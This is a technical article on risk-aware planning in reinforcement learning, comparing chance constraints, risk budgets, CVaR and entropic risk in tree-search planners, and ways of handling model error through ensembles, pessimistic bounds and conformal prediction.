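A limit the agent is allowed to relax produced fewer failures than a fixed one, probably because a fixed limit can exclude every action, leaving the search no basis for preferring a slightly risky action to a very risky one. The last row suggests that by the end of training, search added little to safety, though it raised the reward somewhat. One failure in 100 episodes is still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%.

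These planners differ in what they store and in what their theory promises:

| Planner | Stored at each node | How the limit works | Theoretical guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAlph | Average reward; predicted reward and risk | Linear program and a risk budget | None with a learned predictor |
| CC-POMCP | Average reward and cost | One adjustable price on cost | Search converges at each decision, but the budget update can break the limit |
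| C-MCTS | Average reward | Trained critic cuts off costly branches | Sketched argument that training ends in a policy within the limit, in the training simulator |
| T-UCT | Curve of reward against cost | Mixes two actions and divides the budget among outcomes | Expected cost as close to the limit as desired, with enough simulations |
| ConstrainedZero | Average reward and failure probability; a movable limit | Excludes actions above the limit | None once the risk estimates are learned |

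### Does a budget reward good luck?

An agent that deducts each risk it takes from its risk budget must be more careful after surviving a risky step. Suppose the limit is 5% and the first step carries a 4% risk of failure. An agent that survives has a budget of (0.05 − 0.04)/0.96, or about 1%, for the remaining steps. The common worry that a lucky agent can take larger risks later does apply to an agent that deducts only the failures that have happened. Its budget would stay at 5%, and after ten steps with a 4% risk each, it would have failed with a probability of about one third. ConstrainedZero also starts each decision with its full target, and it relies on its network to predict the risks the agent will take later.

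But a correct budget can still move risk from one branch to another. In the example with actions *a* and *b*, the agent sometimes knowingly takes a 70% risk under a 60% limit, and its only justification is that the draw might have selected *b*. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In its example, a rover must choose between two tunnels, with a limit of 5 on expected cost. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which would damage the rover's wheels at a cost of 10. The other tunnel is known to be clear. The rover then gets a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. If the reading indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8. The optimal policy still drives into tunnel A, because a reading of "no rocks" would have meant an expected cost of 2, and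 the average of 8 and 2 is 5, which is within the limit.

A limit on the overall probability of failure can allow more risk in a situation the less likely that situation is. For example, under a 5% limit, an agent that takes no risk in 95% of cases may fail with certainty in the remaining 5%. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) warn in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* that a limit may become unreasonably loose in states the agent is unlikely to visit.

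They also discuss the opposite problem, which Moshe Haviv raised in 1996. In the example, an agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. Half the time, chance puts it in a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise it can choose between a safer option and one that gives twice the reward but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The second option is within the limit by itself, but the average across both cases is then 15%. The agent must therefore refuse that option, even though it already knows it has avoided the bad region.

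Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal if each later state gets its own limit, adjusted for what the other branches use up. In Haviv's example, the adjusted limit is 5%. The adjustment makes the mathematics consistent, but they accept that it won't satisfy someone who thinks past possibilities should not affect present choices.

Ho and colleagues instead require that, after every possible history, the expected cost of the actions already taken plus the expected cost still to come stays within the limit. The rover then can't justify entering tunnel A by counting a favourable reading it didn't get. They proved that under this rule some optimal policy never needs to randomise, so the agent doesn't have to choose a dangerous action by lot. In a simplified version of the cave problem, the best policy under the ordinary limit earns 12 points, while one that avoids the gamble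 from the start earns 10.

The stricter rule can forbid too much. In the counterexample that Kurečka and colleagues used against CC-POMCP, it would forbid the first action because one outcome has an unavoidable cost of 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.5. The right rule depends on whom the limit protects. Limiting the average risk is enough for an operator of a thousand unmanned rovers who cares only about total losses, even if some rovers take tunnel A when failure is likely. But that limit wouldn't protect a passenger whose rover had a reading that indicated rocks.

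## Planning for the worst outcomes rather than the average

A chance constraint treats all failures as equally bad and ignores bad outcomes that fall short of failure. A designer may also care how bad the worst outcomes are, and the average return doesn't show this. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One action always returns 5, while another returns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both average 5, so a tree search that stores only the average for each action can't distinguish them, however long it runs.

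### Conditional value-at-risk and its alternatives

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction τ of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X)=\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau}F^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

Here X is the return, and F⁻¹(u) is the return a fraction u of the way through the outcomes, ordered from worst to best. For the gamble between 0 and 10, the worst 25% of outcomes are all zeros, so the CVaR is 0. The worst 75% contains all the zeros and half the tens, so the CVaR is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 3.33. At τ = 1, the CVaR is the ordinary average, which is 5. The guaranteed return of 5 has a CVaR of 5 at every τ, so a planner that maximises CVaR chooses it whenever τ is below 1.

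For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. A limit on the CVaR of cost also limits the probability of a high cost. If the worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of at most 10, then at most 5% of episodes have a cost above 10.

Variance, entropic risk and the probability of failure are other ways to measure risk. They can rank the same options differently:

| Option | Average | Variance | CVaR, worst 10% | Entropic value, β = 0.1 | Chance of a return below 1 |
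|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sure 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Even chance of 0 or 10 | 5 | 25 | 0 | 3.8 | 50% |
| Even chance of 5 or 15 | 10 | 25 | 5 | 8.8 | 0% |
| 99% chance of 6, 1% chance of −94 | 5 | 99 | −4 | −48 | 1% |

*Variance* weights outcomes above the average the same as outcomes equally far below it. A planner that maximises the average reward minus λ times the variance will choose a certain reward of 5 over an equal chance of 5 or 15 whenever λ is above 0.2, even though the gamble never gives less than 5.

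The *probability of failure* does not depend on the size of the loss. If a return below 1 counts as failure, the option with a 1% chance of −94 looks much safer than the gamble between 0 and 10.

The *entropic value* of a return X is −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βX)], where β sets the degree of caution. It counts every outcome but gives bad ones exponentially more weight, so a 1% chance of −94 outweighs everything else in the table. The right β depends on the units of reward. If the designer switches from pounds to pence and leaves β unchanged, the agent becomes far more cautious.

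CVaR doesn't have this problem, because it scales with the rewards. But it depends only on the tail. The sure 5 and the gamble between 5 and 15 have the same CVaR at the worst 10%, so an agent that maximises only CVaR has no reason to prefer the gamble.

### Whole-return and nested CVaR

When an episode has several steps, a designer can apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode, or at every step. Researchers call the whole-return version *static* and the step-by-step version *nested*. Nested CVaR works backwards from the end of the episode:

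$$V(s)=\max_a\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

where s′ is the random next state.

Suppose τ is 50% and an episode is equally likely to follow branch A or branch B. Branch A returns 0 or 10, and branch B returns 4 or 6, again with equal probability. The four returns 0, 4, 6 and 10 are therefore equally likely. The worst half is 0 and 4, so the static CVaR is their average, 2. The nested version first replaces each branch with its own worst half, which gives 0 for A and 4 for B. It then takes the worst half of those two values, which is 0.

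Nesting compounds pessimism across steps, but it can also make the agent less cautious than static CVaR would. With τ = 5% and ten random steps, the nested value can depend entirely on a chain of ten 1-in-20 events, which has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion. For an example of the opposite effect, suppose the first step leads to a return of 0 with a probability of 40%, and otherwise to a branch that returns 0 one time in six and 10 the rest of the time. Half of all outcomes are 0, so the static CVaR at the worst 50% is 0. The nested value is 1.33, because the worst half of the branch's outcomes includes some 10s.

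### When the agent changes its mind

Static CVaR can make an agent abandon its own plan, a problem known as *time inconsistency*. Suppose an episode is equally likely to enter branch B, which returns 20, or branch A, where the agent chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. With τ = 50%, the worst half of episodes are those that reach A. At the start, the agent therefore maximizes its average return in A and plans to gamble, because the gamble averages 5. If it reaches A and applies the same measure to the remaining return, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is 0, so it takes the sure 4.

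This matters for the planners described so far because they search again at every step. One solution is to fix a threshold at the start and keep it. CVaR has an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X)=\max_{w}\Big\{w-\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,w-X)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a given threshold w, maximising this means minimising the average shortfall below w. In the example, w can be 10, which gives the sure 4 a shortfall of 6 and the gamble an average shortfall of 5, so the agent still gambles when it reaches A. However, it must keep track of the threshold and the reward it has already collected, much as an agent with a risk budget must keep track of how much of it is left.

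With nested CVaR, the agent values branch A at 4 from the start and takes the sure 4 when it gets there. Its plan stays consistent without any memory of past rewards, which suits tree search. Static CVaR is easier to interpret and test. A designer can require that the slowest 5% of journeys take no more than an hour on average, then check this by running many journeys. A nested value is harder to interpret because it doesn't correspond to a simple statistic of whole journeys.

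A planner that uses entropic risk doesn't have to choose between the two versions. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) describes entropic risk as the only risk measure that a planner can calculate exactly by working backwards one step at a time. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the planner can average over later steps first and combine the results. In the example with two branches and no choices, β = 0.1 gives 3.80 for branch A and 4.95 for branch B. Combining them gives 4.36, the same as applying the formula to all four returns at once.

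With discounting, β must be multiplied by γ at every step, because later gambles affect the total less. If γ is 0.9, β falls to about 35% of its original value after ten steps. The best action can therefore depend on the time step as well as the state.

### CATSO and PATSO: storing distributions in the tree

Trinh and colleagues built two planners that store a distribution of returns for each action in the search tree. CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) counts how many sampled returns fall nearest to each value on a grid. PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism) stores the returns themselves, each with a weight, and merges the two closest values if it reaches its storage limit.

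To select an action during the search, both planners draw a random distribution for each action, based on the returns recorded so far. The fewer the returns, the more these draws vary. The planner then chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\tilde c_\tau(s,a)+C\,\frac{T_s^{1/4}}{T_{s,a}^{1/2}},$$

where c̃ is the CVaR of the random draw, T_s is the number of visits to the state, T_{s,a} is the number of times the search has tried the action, and C sets the amount of exploration. After 10,000 visits to a state, the bonus is C for an action tried 100 times and 0.2C for one tried 2,500 times.

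In the backup step, each state passes a single value up the tree, which is the average CVaR of its actions, weighted by visits. If the search has tried an action with a CVaR of 4 on 90 visits and one with a CVaR of 0 on 10, the state's value is 3.6. This value approaches 4 as the search concentrates on the better action. For the action that led to this state, the search then records the reward plus γ times 3.6 as one more sampled return. Because each state passes on only this value, the planners estimate nested CVaR.

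Trinh and colleagues proved that the average error of the value at the root is at most

$$\frac{C'}{\sqrt n}+O\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

after n simulations, where C′ is a constant and Δ is the spacing of CATSO's grid. Four times as many simulations halve the search error but leave the grid error unchanged. PATSO has no grid error, but merging values causes a similar one. Both are divided by τ, so for the worst 5% of outcomes an error in the stored distribution can count up to 20 times. The proof assumes a tree of finite depth, bounded rewards, an exact simulator and a single best action in every state. It also assumes a fixed grid, whereas the version of CATSO in the experiments adjusts its grid during the search.

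The experiments used five small problems with safe and risky options. The table compares the two planners with UCT, which ignores risk. Each cell gives the static CVaR of the return, followed by the number of catastrophes in 200 test episodes, averaged over 50 runs.

| Problem (τ) | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risky treasure (25%) | −10.0 / 119.8 | 2.0 / 0 | 2.0 / 0 |
| Road network (5%) | −31.7 / 2.8 | −31.4 / 3.4 | −28.2 / 0 |
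| Windy cliff (5%) | −14.6 / 8.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Repeated betting (25%) | −16.0 / 21.1 | −5.6 / 2.0 | −13.7 / 8.5 |
| Guarded maze (25%) | −0.13 / 61.7 | −0.04 / 1.3 | −0.04 / 0 |

Storing distributions clearly helped in most of these problems. The exception is CATSO on the road network, where it had slightly more catastrophes than UCT. Trinh and colleagues compared their planners only with searches that ignore risk, so the results don't show whether CATSO or PATSO is better than other risk-averse planners.

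An accurate value estimate also didn't guarantee a good choice. On the road network, CATSO's estimate at the root was much closer to the correct nested value than PATSO's (off by 1.4 compared with 5.1), but only PATSO avoided every catastrophe. In the betting game, PATSO's estimate was closer, but it went bankrupt four times as often as CATSO. The error bound covers only the estimated value, not the quality of the chosen action. The tests also measured static CVaR, while the planners optimised nested CVaR.

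The treasure problem shows how extreme this objective can be. Going for the treasure gives a reward of 500 with a probability of 40% and −10 otherwise, for an average of 194. CATSO and PATSO choose a guaranteed reward of 2 instead. They would make the same choice if the treasure were worth 5 million, because the worst 25% of outcomes would still all be −10.

The entropic planner of Santos and colleagues would respond to a larger prize, though only slightly if β is high. It stores an entropic estimate for each action and, in its simplest setting, uses the same form of exploration bonus as CATSO. Its error also falls with the square root of the number of simulations, but the bound on that error includes a factor of exp(2βR), where R is the largest possible cost of a single step. With R = 1, raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound by about 7.4, and offsetting that takes about 55 times as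 many simulations. In small experiments, including one on packing items into bins, changing β moved the planner between average-seeking and cautious behaviour.

### Limiting the tail while maximising average reward

A designer can avoid the treasure problem by using CVaR as a limit on cost instead of as the objective. The CVaR-MCTS planner in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (Zhang, Ghosh and Lan, 2025) maximises average reward while keeping the CVaR of total cost within a limit. Unlike in the notation above, the paper's α is one minus the tail fraction, so α = 0.9 means the worst 10%.

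With a single cost, the search picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q+\beta_R\,b-\lambda\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}+\beta_C\,b-B\big),\qquad b=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}} .$$

Q is the action's average reward, B is what remains of the cost limit, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s,a) is the number of times the action has been tried there. The exploration bonus b is large for rarely tried actions. It appears with weight β_R to encourage exploration and with weight β_C to make the cost estimate more pessimistic, so its net weight is β_R − λβ_C. If λ rises above β_R/β_C, the net weight becomes negative and the search avoids unfamiliar actions, which is cautious but may leave a safe alternative undiscovered.

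A second version, W-MCTS, adds a margin to the estimated CVaR. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to the state. It covers all distributions within a certain *Wasserstein distance* of the sampled one, meaning those that can be made by moving the sampled distribution's probability only a short distance on average. The guaranteed confidence depends on the margin's initial size, ε₀. With ε₀ = 1, the published bound on that confidence can't exceed 73%, however long the search runs.

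Zhang and colleagues tested both planners on four simulated driving tasks, with 30 runs each. On the motorway task, W-MCTS had an average reward of 0.836 and a CVaR of 0.236 over the worst 10%. The figures were 0.763 and 0.298 for CVaR-MCTS, and 0.414 and 0.695 for ordinary tree search. The other three tasks gave similar results.

These results are hard to interpret. The limit was 4 for the total cost over 20 steps, or 0.2 per step. If the published CVaRs are totals, even ordinary search was far within the limit, but if they are averages per step, every planner exceeded it. Given enough simulations, ordinary search should earn at least as much reward as a planner with a safety limit. Its low reward suggests that it was far from the best it could do, so part of the new planners' advantage may come from the quality of their search rather than their treatment of risk. The comparison is clearer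 in a simpler grid world, where both new planners brought the CVaR below the limit within 2,000 episodes and ordinary search never did.

### A model can predict averages correctly and miss the risk

All these planners assume a simulator that gives the right range of outcomes. A learned model may get this range wrong even if its average predictions are perfect. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) studies models that predict the correct expected return for every policy. Such a *value-equivalent* model is enough to find the policy with the highest average return, but it can leave out any detail that doesn't affect averages.

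Their counterexample has one state and two actions. Action *a* always earns 0, and action *b* earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. A value-equivalent model can replace *b*'s random reward with a constant 0, because the average is the same. With γ = 0.5, the true return from always choosing *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 2. Its CVaR at the worst 10% is −1.8, but the model predicts 0. A planner that uses this model therefore rates *b* as no riskier than *a*.

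Kastner and colleagues proved that value equivalence guarantees the best policy only for risk measures that depend on the average alone. For other risk measures, the loss can be large. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 90% and nothing otherwise. A value-equivalent model may represent this as a certain reward of 90. A planner that maximises the CVaR of the worst 10% will then choose this action over one with a certain reward of 80, although the chosen action's true CVaR is 0.

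A model that reproduces the whole distribution of returns for every policy is enough to plan for any risk measure. Learning such a model exactly is impractical, because describing a distribution can take infinitely many numbers. Kastner and colleagues instead match a few chosen statistics of the return, such as its average and the average of its square. They train the model so that the states it predicts have the same return statistics as the states that actually follow. The planner can then find the best policy for any risk measure that is a weighted sum of those statistics.

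In three small environments, they matched only the first two statistics, the average and the average square. These don't determine CVaR, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the resulting policies still had better CVaR at the worst 50% than policies from value-equivalent models. In an options-trading simulation with 10,000 steps of experience, adding their model improved an existing risk-averse algorithm at every tail fraction below about 80%. A value-equivalent model performed poorly at the smaller fractions, consistent with the theory. Their model's advantage over a conventional model, which is meant to predict everything, also grew when they added irrelevant variables to the state.

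### RiskZero

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, searches with a learned model of this kind. The model predicts rewards, future value and promising actions from an abstract state, without reproducing what the agent observes. *RiskZero* (Yassin and Wen, 2026) extends MuZero to handle risk by learning distributions of rewards and future returns instead of averages. Its model also predicts a distribution for the return accumulated so far.

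For each path in the search tree, RiskZero draws many samples of the accumulated return, the rewards along the path, and the return after the path ends. It adds the three together to get samples of the whole return, sorts these from worst to best, and averages them with weights that depend on the risk measure. For example, if the samples are 3, 5, 7, and 9, CVaR at the worst 50% is the average of 3 and 5, which is 4. Including the accumulated return lets the search evaluate the risk of the whole episode, whereas CATSO and PATSO evaluate risk step by step.

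Yassin and Wen proved that the method converges to the best stationary policy for the chosen risk measure. *RiskZero*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, claims consistently better results than leading risk-averse methods in environments with image input and in larger combinatorial problems.

So far, RiskZero handles only discrete actions, deterministic dynamics and stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step. With deterministic dynamics, chance can affect the reward but not the next state, so RiskZero cannot model the car behind a lorry that may brake without warning. Predicting several possible next states would require combining RiskZero with Stochastic MuZero, an existing extension of MuZero for random environments.

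### How many simulations a rare disaster takes

A smaller tail contains fewer simulations. Suppose an action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a cost of 1,000 and otherwise costs nothing. The CVaR of its cost at the worst 1% is 100. If a search simulates the action 500 times, there is a 61% chance that this cost never occurs and the estimated CVaR is 0. If it occurs once, the worst 1% consists of five simulations and the estimate is 200. The estimate can't equal 100 with 500 simulations, because it changes in steps of 200.

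To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand disaster at least once, a planner has to simulate the same action from the same state about 3,000 times. For a one-in-a-million disaster, it needs about 3 million simulations. SafeDreamer runs 3,000 rollouts per decision, but each one follows a different plan, so they don't count as 3,000 simulations of the same action.

Zhang and colleagues give a number of visits per node that is enough to make their CVaR estimate reliable:

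$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2\beta_C^2}{(1-\alpha)^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \beta_C=\sqrt2 .$$

K is the number of cost limits, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted probability of a larger error. With one limit, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 5,900 visits for the worst 50% of outcomes, 148,000 for the worst 10% and 14.8 million for the worst 1%. These figures are probably pessimistic, because the formula requires a hundred times as many simulations when the tail is a tenth of the size, while a planner needs only ten times as many to get the same number of samples in the tail.

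The published experiments avoid most of this difficulty because their disasters are common. In Trinh and colleagues' road network, the highest toll on each road has a 40% probability, and the treasure gamble fails 60% of the time. A gust on the cliff has a 2% probability, so even 10,000 simulations can include many falls.

A planner can study rare disasters more easily by simulating them more often than they occur and reducing their weight to match, a technique called importance sampling. It can also learn the risk before it has to act, as RAlph and ConstrainedZero do, so that simulations from many episodes contribute to each estimate. Both approaches need a simulator in which the disaster can happen. Otherwise, running more simulations will make the estimated CVaR look more reliable without ever revealing the disaster.

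## What happens when the model is wrong

The argument for lookahead assumes that the model is accurate enough over the planning horizon, which cannot be checked by running simulations, however many. An agent with little data needs some way to detect where that assumption may fail.

To do so, it has to separate randomness in the environment from *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and, unlike randomness, can be removed by collecting more. Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge ten times. One bridge collapses at random in 10% of crossings. A second bridge either always holds or always collapses, and the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that it always collapses. For a single crossing, the two bridges are equally risky. Over ten crossings, the probability of a collapse rises to 65% for the first bridge but stays at 10% for the second, because the first crossing shows whether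 it holds.

An agent that confuses the two will misjudge its risks. SMBPO, for instance, picks one of its networks at random for every step of a rollout. If one network in ten predicted a collapse, 65% of rollouts with ten crossings would contain a collapse. Switching networks can also hide a danger, because one network may correctly predict a steady drift towards a hazard while the others' predictions keep pulling the rollout back.

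### How small errors grow

In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors compound. Suppose a one-step prediction is wrong by at most ε, and a difference between two states can grow by a factor of at most L per step. After H steps, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^{H}-1}{L-1}.$$

With a one-step error of 0.01, the growth factor makes an enormous difference:

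| Growth per step (L) | 10 steps | 26 steps | 50 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 11.6 |

These are worst cases, since real errors partly cancel out. But the formula can also be too optimistic. Thomas and colleagues point out that a rollout may drift into states unlike any in the training data, where the one-step error increases.

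Replanning at every step limits the effect of model errors, but checking whether the car can stop takes a 26-step rollout, and the result still depends on its final steps.

Training can also reduce compounding errors. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to plan movements for a simulated two-joint arm from camera images. The arm reached its target in 83.5% of attempts when they trained the model on its own five-step rollouts, but in only 24.5% when they trained it only on single steps.

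### How search finds the errors

A model can be accurate for most plans and still be dangerous to plan with. Suppose its safety check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans. If a planner tries 1,000 unsafe plans with high rewards, about ten will pass. The planner then chooses the plan with the highest reward among those that pass, so if unsafe plans earn more reward than safe ones, it will almost certainly choose one of these ten.

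A wider search gives the planner more chances to find a false pass, an unsafe plan wrongly judged safe. Even with only 100 unsafe plans, the probability of at least one false pass is 63% if errors are independent. Similar plans tend to share errors, however, so a real search may find many false passes or none.

Background training has the same weakness. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) describes how a policy can "overfit" to its model by exploiting the model's inaccuracies. The error becomes part of the policy, so the agent repeats it without further search.

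Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone is not evidence of safety. In their hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle that is hidden from view. Its model has lost track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, so the planner chooses it. By the time the robot sees the obstacle, a delay in carrying out commands may leave too little time to stop.

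### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task from the same data. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in a different order. Their predictions usually end up similar where data is plentiful, but can differ where it is scarce.

Each network in SMBPO's ensemble predicts an average next state and a spread around it. Suppose five networks predict the gap between a car and a lorry, each with a spread of half a metre. On a dry road their averages lie between 18.9 and 19.1 metres, so most of the uncertainty is about what the lorry driver will do. On ice the averages range from 15 to 22 metres, which suggests the networks haven't learned how the car behaves there.

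Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than disagreement is that it is wrong, because the networks share their data and usually their design, so they can all make the same mistake. Ensembles also take a lot of computation when the model is large. Instead, As and colleagues train one network, estimate a distribution over its weights from the values those weights take during training, and draw several plausible models from that distribution.

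### A guarantee for calibrated models

If a model can put reliable limits on its own errors, an agent can plan for the worst outcome within them. Thomas and colleagues proved a safety guarantee on this basis. Their theoretical model predicts a set of possible next states, written T̂(s,a), instead of a single one. The model is *calibrated* if this set always contains the true next state. The agent then values each action by

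$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\;\max_{a'}\;\underline{Q}(s',a').$$

Here r̃ is the reward, with the penalty −C in failure states. The agent assumes that the worst state in the set will follow, and that it will then take the best action available. Thomas and colleagues call this calculation the *Bellmin operator*, after the standard Bellman operator, which uses a single next state. Repeating it always leads to the same values, because each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. If the model is calibrated, these values can't exceed the true ones.

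By the theorem, the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe if some action in the current state has a pessimistic value of at least r_min/(1 − γ). The proof uses the penalty formula from SMBPO, which keeps the true value of every unsafe action below this threshold. An unsafe action's pessimistic value must then be below the threshold too, so it can't be the highest.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0. Suppose braking has a pessimistic value of 30, because the car can still stop from the smallest gap in the predicted set. Accelerating has a value of −5, because one state in its set is irrecoverable. The agent brakes, and the theorem guarantees that this is safe. On ice, every action's predicted set may include a skid into the lorry, which would make every value negative. Braking might still be safe, but the theorem would no longer apply.

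The guarantee also covers only one action at a time. A safe action leads to a state that is safe, but the agent may be unable to identify another safe action there. Thomas and colleagues expect the theorem's condition to fail far from the data, where a calibrated model has to predict very large sets. They think the condition plausibly holds in states the agent has already visited.

SMBPO's experimental results don't test the theorem, because the algorithm averages over its networks instead of using the worst case. Even the worst case over an ensemble wouldn't meet the theorem's calibration requirement, because the networks' average predictions are only a few points, which will almost never include the exact next state in a continuous environment.

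### Stopping rollouts when the networks disagree

Instead of planning for the worst case, an agent can limit how much it relies on uncertain predictions. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, did this in an algorithm called CMBPO. They first derived a bound on the true cost of a new policy π′ that an agent has trained partly in its model:

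$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{L_C}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\delta_C}{1-\gamma}\Big[\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon_\pi^2+2\epsilon_\pi\epsilon_m\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the cost of the old policy π, and the second is the change in cost the model predicts. In the last term, ε_π measures how much the policy has changed, ε_m measures the model's error, and δ_C is the largest one-step inconsistency in the model's cost estimates. With γ = 0.99, δ_C = 1 and ε_π = 0.01, the last term is 4 for a perfect model, 12 when ε_m is 0.01 and 84 when it is 0.1. If the policy doesn't change, the last term is zero however large the model's error is, because the old policy's cost is known from real experience.

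The agent can't measure ε_m directly, so CMBPO uses the disagreement between its networks instead. This measure compares the gap between two networks' predictions with the spread they predict. If two networks with the same spread differ by 0.2, the disagreement is 2 when the spread is 0.1, but only 0.02 when it is 1.

CMBPO adds up the disagreement along each rollout and ends the rollout when the total reaches a limit. It also uses a larger share of real data when the average disagreement rises. Suppose the agent starts with 10% real data and an average disagreement of 1. The share of model-generated data times the average disagreement is then capped at 0.9. If the average disagreement later rises to 3, at least 70% of the data must be real.

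Zanger and colleagues tested CMBPO on simulated robots that earned reward for running. The robots had to keep away from walls or a moving object, or stay within a corridor. The table gives the total cost each algorithm incurred before it found a policy that met the cost limit and reached a set return.

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO with multiplier | TRPO with multiplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant between walls | 18,000 | 527,000 | 422,000 | 385,000 |
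| Cheetah behind a moving object | 58,000 | 100,000 | 515,000 | 223,000 |
| Ant on a circle | 107,000 | 2,395,000 | 1,548,000 | 1,576,000 |

CMBPO kept to the limit slightly less closely than the other constrained algorithms during training. It incurred less total cost mainly because it needed 10 to 20 times less experience, by the paper's estimate. The researchers ran CMBPO with four random seeds and the other algorithms with only two.

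Adaptive rollouts clearly helped. When Zanger and colleagues lengthened the rollouts on a fixed schedule instead, the critics often deteriorated, sometimes permanently. The benefit of adjusting the share of real data was less clear. CMBPO did poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, which Zanger and colleagues attribute partly to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings.

As and colleagues object that this approach makes no use of epistemic uncertainty when accurate predictions are rare. A rollout that stops before reaching unfamiliar states adds no cost for what might happen in them, so the agent has no reason to avoid those states unless the critic predicts danger there.

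### Putting a price on uncertainty

Another option is to treat the model's uncertainty as a cost. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CAP), Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022) add κ times the uncertainty to a plan's predicted cost. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and a plan has a predicted cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 4. The plan meets the limit when κ is 2, since the total is 18, but exceeds it when κ is 5, since the total is 30.

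If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the model's error, any policy that stays within the limit with the penalty added also stays within it in reality. Nobody knows in advance how large κ must be, so CAP adjusts it during training, raising it when the real cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Like a Lagrange multiplier, κ therefore rises only after the agent has caused too much harm.

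### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

LAMBDA, the method of As and colleagues, uses a set of plausible models 𝒫 in two opposite ways. It looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\;J_R(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\;J_C(\pi,p)\le d .$$

The agent estimates reward using the most favourable model, which encourages it to try promising behaviour. It estimates cost using the least favourable model, which is meant to keep those trials safe.

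LAMBDA samples several models, runs the same policy in each from the same starting state, and takes the highest reward and the highest cost. Suppose five models predict costs of 10, 12, 14, 18 and 31 for a policy, and the limit is 25. The average is 17, so an agent that averaged over the models would accept the policy. LAMBDA uses 31, so it changes the policy. The highest reward may come from another model, so LAMBDA can plan for a combination of reward and cost that no single model predicts.

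The method assumes the true environment belongs to the set of plausible models. Even if it does, five samples may miss the worst case. If the true cost is like one more draw from the same distribution, it will exceed all five samples one time in six. Reducing that to one in twenty would take 19 samples.

In tests by As and colleagues, LAMBDA met its cost limits in all six tasks of a Safety Gym benchmark with camera images and beat other model-based and model-free methods. But SafeDreamer achieved lower cost without this kind of pessimism, which suggests that improving the model may make an agent safer than planning cautiously with a worse model.

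### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* can put a limit on a model's errors without assuming that the model or its uncertainty estimates are any good. It works as follows:

1. Set aside some real transitions that the model has not trained on, and measure its prediction error on each.
2. Sort the errors by size. For n transitions and a permitted failure probability δ, find the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
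3. Around every new prediction, draw a region that contains all errors up to that size.

With 99 transitions and δ = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest error. A new error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding this limit if it is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A poor model has larger errors, so its region is larger.

Each step of a plan needs a stricter limit on its probability of failure than the plan as a whole. If the total probability of failure over 15 steps must be at most 10%, each step may fail with a probability of at most 0.67%. This requires at least 149 transitions. With fewer, the required rank is beyond that of the largest error, so the region becomes infinite.

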